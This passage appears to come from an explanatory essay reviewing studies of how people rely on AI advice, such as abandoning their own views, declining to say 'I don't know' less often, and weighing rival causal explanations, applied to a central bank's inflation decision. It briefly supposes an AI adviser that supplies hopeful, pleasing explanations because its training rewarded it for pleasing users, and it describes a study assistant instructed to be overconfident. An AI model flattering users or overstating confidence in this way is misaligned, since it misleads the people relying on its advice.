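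In another small study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) watched 20 professionals work with an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often left parts unfinished so that they could break the problem down and check the agent's work.

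Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before stating their own. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, similarly proposes standing instructions that tell an agent to state its choices explicitly and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

The trial tested none of these suggestions. Its results give some reason to doubt that asking for the analyst's view first would be enough, since 60% of analysts who had taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed. Giving the analyst both arguments might work better because the agent would no longer favor one side, though the analyst would still have to decide which argument was stronger.

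### Forgetting how to say "I don't know"

Sometimes the right response to a question is to withhold judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people still do so when an AI offers an answer. The 3,132 participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice wouldn't be sensible delegation.

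In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. In a repeat that used stored AI answers to rule out technical failures, the rates were 44% and 3%.

The third experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. People without AI averaged 29.6 and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence was close to their accuracy. People with access to AI averaged 75.9 and were right 10% of the time. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have replaced some correct answers as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

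Money made some difference. Other participants in that experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. They asked the AI for help less often and were right more often, but still declined only 2% of the time. With AI, they were right on 17% of questions and wrong on about 81%. They lost an average of 6.4 cents per question, compared with about 1.3 cents without AI and nothing if they had declined every question.

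Reminding people of the payment before each question worked a little better. In that experiment, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 2% when no money was at stake. But people without AI declined 41% of the time under the same payment rule. The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines now often do, and the results were similar.

Marcoccia and colleagues haven't tested an AI that is usually right, and film trivia is very different from monetary policy. A central bank also can't decline to set an interest rate, but it can decline to settle on an explanation of inflation and keep some probability for "none of these". The experiments suggest that officials may stop doing so once an adviser gives them a fluent answer.

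All the advice in these experiments consisted of a single answer. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that a web search may turn up conflicting sources, which could make people pause, while a language model gives one decisive answer. An adviser that presented two plausible explanations might also make people pause.

### A careful assistant and an overconfident one

If people follow an adviser closely, its calibration should matter a great deal. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 991 people, who answered six forecasting questions with the help of an AI assistant. One group's assistant had instructions to follow the practices of superforecasters, and another's had instructions to be overconfident and neglect past frequencies. A control group used an older, weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

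The careful assistant and the overconfident one both improved people's accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. One question produced extreme results, and without it the careful assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. This fits the idea that careful advice is better, but the researchers made that comparison after seeing the data. The control group also had a less capable model, so the study can't separate the value of a forecast from the value of a better assistant.

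Overconfidence may have done so little harm partly because people combine advice with their own opinion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured how far people moved from their first forecast towards the advice they saw. People gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI system and 0.55 to advice from either a personal AI assistant or a human expert, though all three estimates were imprecise.

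Suppose an official at the central bank starts with a 0.5 chance that a rate rise will work, and gives the adviser's forecast a weight of 0.65. If the adviser uses only the excess-demand model and says 0.8, the official ends up at

0.35 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.695

If the adviser gives the weighted average of 0.64, which is the right answer, the official ends up at 0.591. That is too low by about as much as the official's other forecast is too high. The adviser's extra Brier score error of 0.0256 therefore becomes a difference of only about 0.0006 between the official's two forecasts.

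Suppose the official already believes in excess demand and starts with a forecast of 0.8. The overconfident adviser leaves it there, while the calibrated one lowers it to 0.696 and removes nearly nine tenths of the added Brier score. By this calculation, calibrated advice is most valuable to people who already favour the same theory as the adviser. Reporting only the average improvement in a trial could hide this.

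### Explanations or probabilities?

An adviser can express uncertainty by explaining its reasoning or by giving a probability for every possible answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two among university students with backgrounds in science and engineering.

In one experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles in which they had to infer the missing piece of a pattern. They first answered alone and were right 37.0% of the time. After seeing an AI's answer, they were right 49.8% of the time. Then they saw an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most to the AI. Their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose.

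In two further experiments, Cohen and colleagues gave each group a different kind of help with visual puzzles and with verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's right answers and how often they replaced its wrong answers with the right one.

| Task and help | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
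|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Verbal logic, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Verbal logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, probabilities seemed to help people catch mistakes, but the differences between the kinds of help could be due to chance. On the logic questions, explanations were clearly better. People who read them got 72.5% right, more than the AI did. People who saw probabilities got 47.0%, about the same as those who saw only the AI's answer.

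The probabilities may explain much of this. On the visual puzzles, the AI often spread its probability over several answers, which helped people see where to be suspicious. On the logic questions, it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. A central bank's AI adviser that gave excess demand a probability of 0.95 whatever the evidence would help officials just as little. But the two experiments also used different AI models and different kinds of explanation, and each group had only 20 people. Cohen and colleagues conclude only that the best form of help depends on the task.

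Even explanations in words don't always help people catch mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of correct AI advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad.

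Policy questions are closer to the logic questions than to the puzzles, because the arguments are in words and an economist can check them. But an economist can't prove an account of inflation wrong from its text alone, so the logic results are probably the best a bank could hope for. Even on the logic questions, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

### Choosing between causal models

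Most of these trials asked people whether to accept an answer. Economists have also studied what people do when they see several causal models of the same data. In *Choosing Between Causal Interpretations*, Ambuehl and Thysen gave participants data that could have come from more than one causal mechanism, along with interpretations that implied different actions. The participants mostly behaved in one of three ways. Some followed the interpretation that promised the best result, some checked how well each interpretation fitted the data, and the largest group chose cautiously by looking at how badly each action might turn out.

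None of these is the weighted average that a calibrated adviser would use. The table shows how each would turn out for the committee member who counts high inflation as a loss of 10 and a rate rise as a loss of 1. Lower figures are better.

| Causal model | Weight | Expected loss with a rise | Expected loss without a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess demand | 0.5 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Supply shock | 0.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
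| Expectations | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Weighted average | | 4.6 | 5.6 |

The weighted average favours the rise. A cautious member compares the worst figure in each column, 7.0 and 6.0, and votes against the rise. This member ignores the weights, and so would vote the same way even if the supply shock had a weight of only 0.01. A hopeful member sees the 3.0 and votes for the rise, and would do so even if excess demand had a weight of 0.01.

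A member who acts only on the explanation that fits best would also vote for the rise at first. But once the news about energy prices raises the weight of the supply shock to 0.53, this member votes against it, even though the weighted average still narrowly favours the rise.

An adviser who adds explanations can therefore change a decision in a way the evidence doesn't support. The cautious member would vote for the rise if the bank heard only about excess demand, but votes against it after hearing all three explanations, and does 1.0 worse on average. Caution is easier to defend when nobody trusts the weights, which is why Hansen and Sargent look for policies that still work under an unfavourable model. But the bank should choose that approach deliberately, not as a side effect of how its adviser presented the advice.

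Ambuehl and Thysen also found that preferring more complex interpretations was more common than preferring simpler ones. This could be a problem with AI advisers, since a language model can make any explanation arbitrarily elaborate. The adviser should probably describe rival explanations at the same level of detail, unless one has so little support that it deserves less space.

Economists have also modeled the appeal of hopeful explanations. In *A Model of Competing Narratives* (2020), Eliaz and Spiegler treat a political narrative as a causal model and assume that people are drawn to the combination of narrative and policy that promises the best outcome. Charles and Kendall tested related predictions in an experiment reported in *Causal Narratives*, and found that giving people a causal story about a set of data shifted their decisions in the predicted direction. Political speakers have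 a reason to supply hopeful stories, and so would an AI adviser whose training rewarded it for pleasing users.

None of these experiments involved an AI adviser that stated a weight for each explanation and calculated the weighted average. People might use a weighted forecast if the adviser gave them one. They might also read the three explanations and go back to the worst case, just as Koehler's readers misjudged how far experts agreed even when they had the exact numbers.

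*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* hints at how people combine several pieces of advice. When participants saw recommendations from both the company's AI and the personal AI, they gave them average weights of 0.37 and 0.28 in their final forecasts, and gave 0.35 to their own first forecast. The two recommendations had a combined weight of 0.65, the same as the company's AI had when participants saw only its recommendation. On average, then, people blended conflicting advice, though the same averages could also arise if some people followed one source entirely and others ignored it.

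### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, argues that advisers shouldn't start with a recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he points out that people often either follow recommendations blindly or ignore them out of distrust, and that many don't engage with explanations enough to make better decisions. He thinks recommendations take control away from people and don't suit how they make decisions, which is by comparing possibilities. His alternative, "evaluative AI", provides evidence for and against the options a person is considering and leaves the judgment to them.

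One way to build such a system uses a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, it is

log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

The result is positive if the evidence supports the hypothesis, negative if it counts against it, and zero if it isn't diagnostic.

Take the bank's news about energy and service prices. To find its weight of evidence for the supply shock, the adviser compares its probability under that explanation, 0.6, with the average for the other two, using their relative weights: (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.23. The same calculation for each explanation, with natural logarithms, gives:

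| Hypothesis | Probability of the news if true | If false | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess demand | 0.20 | 0.48 | −0.88 |
| Supply shock | 0.60 | 0.23 | +0.97 |
| Expectations | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

An official who suspects excess demand would immediately see that the news counts against that explanation. In Anthropic's trial, an agent that favoured one option rarely gave the analyst that kind of information.

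*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a system based on the weight of evidence. People who used it made more accurate decisions than people who got a recommendation or only an explanation. They were also less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but they rejected correct help slightly more often than people who got a recommendation.

These were classification tasks with correct answers, and a statistical model had learned from many cases how strongly each feature pointed to each answer. A central bank has no such record for explanations of inflation, so its adviser would have to estimate how likely the news would be under each explanation. The language model in Murphy's forecasting tests did this poorly.

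The approach may also suit some users better than others. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more said they relied less on the AI, while people who used its explanations more said they relied on it more. This is only a correlation, so looking at the evidence may make people more independent, or people who distrust AI may be more likely to look at it.

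Evaluative AI leaves the user to think of the possible explanations and to weigh them. Officials who consider only excess demand and expectations will get evidence about those two and may never ask about a supply shock. They also have to combine the evidence with how likely each explanation was beforehand, and analysts trained in Heuer's procedure did no better at this step than untrained ones. An adviser could do both tasks by suggesting explanations that the officials haven't mentioned and by calculating the weight of each explanation after the officials have recorded their own weights.

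### The comparison nobody has made

Each of these studies addresses part of the problem. Anthropic's agent argued for one option at a time, and no group of analysts worked with an agent that argued for both. Le and colleagues compared showing people evidence on several hypotheses with giving them a recommendation, but the hypotheses were categories, not causal models. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gave some people one combined recommendation and others a separate one for each kind of input, such as text or images. People who watched AI debates judged single claims that were either true or false.

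A direct trial would need at least four groups of officials or analysts, all working on the same policy case:

1. The first gets the leading explanation and its forecast, 0.8 in the bank's case.
2. The second gets only the weighted forecast of 0.64, with no explanations.
3. The third gets all three explanations and what each predicts, but no weights or average.
4. The fourth gets the explanations, the weights and the average.

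The second group is important because, if the fourth group did better than the first, the reason might simply be that 0.64 is a better number than 0.8. Comparing the second and fourth groups would show whether the explanations themselves helped, and comparing the third and fourth would show whether explicit weights stop people from choosing by the worst case.

The cases could come from simulated economies, so that the researchers would know the true effect of each policy. Participants would state a probability and make a decision before seeing the advice, after seeing it, and again after receiving a piece of diagnostic news. The last step matters because the second and fourth groups may give the same forecast until the news arrives, but only the fourth has the explanations it needs to revise its forecast to 0.55.
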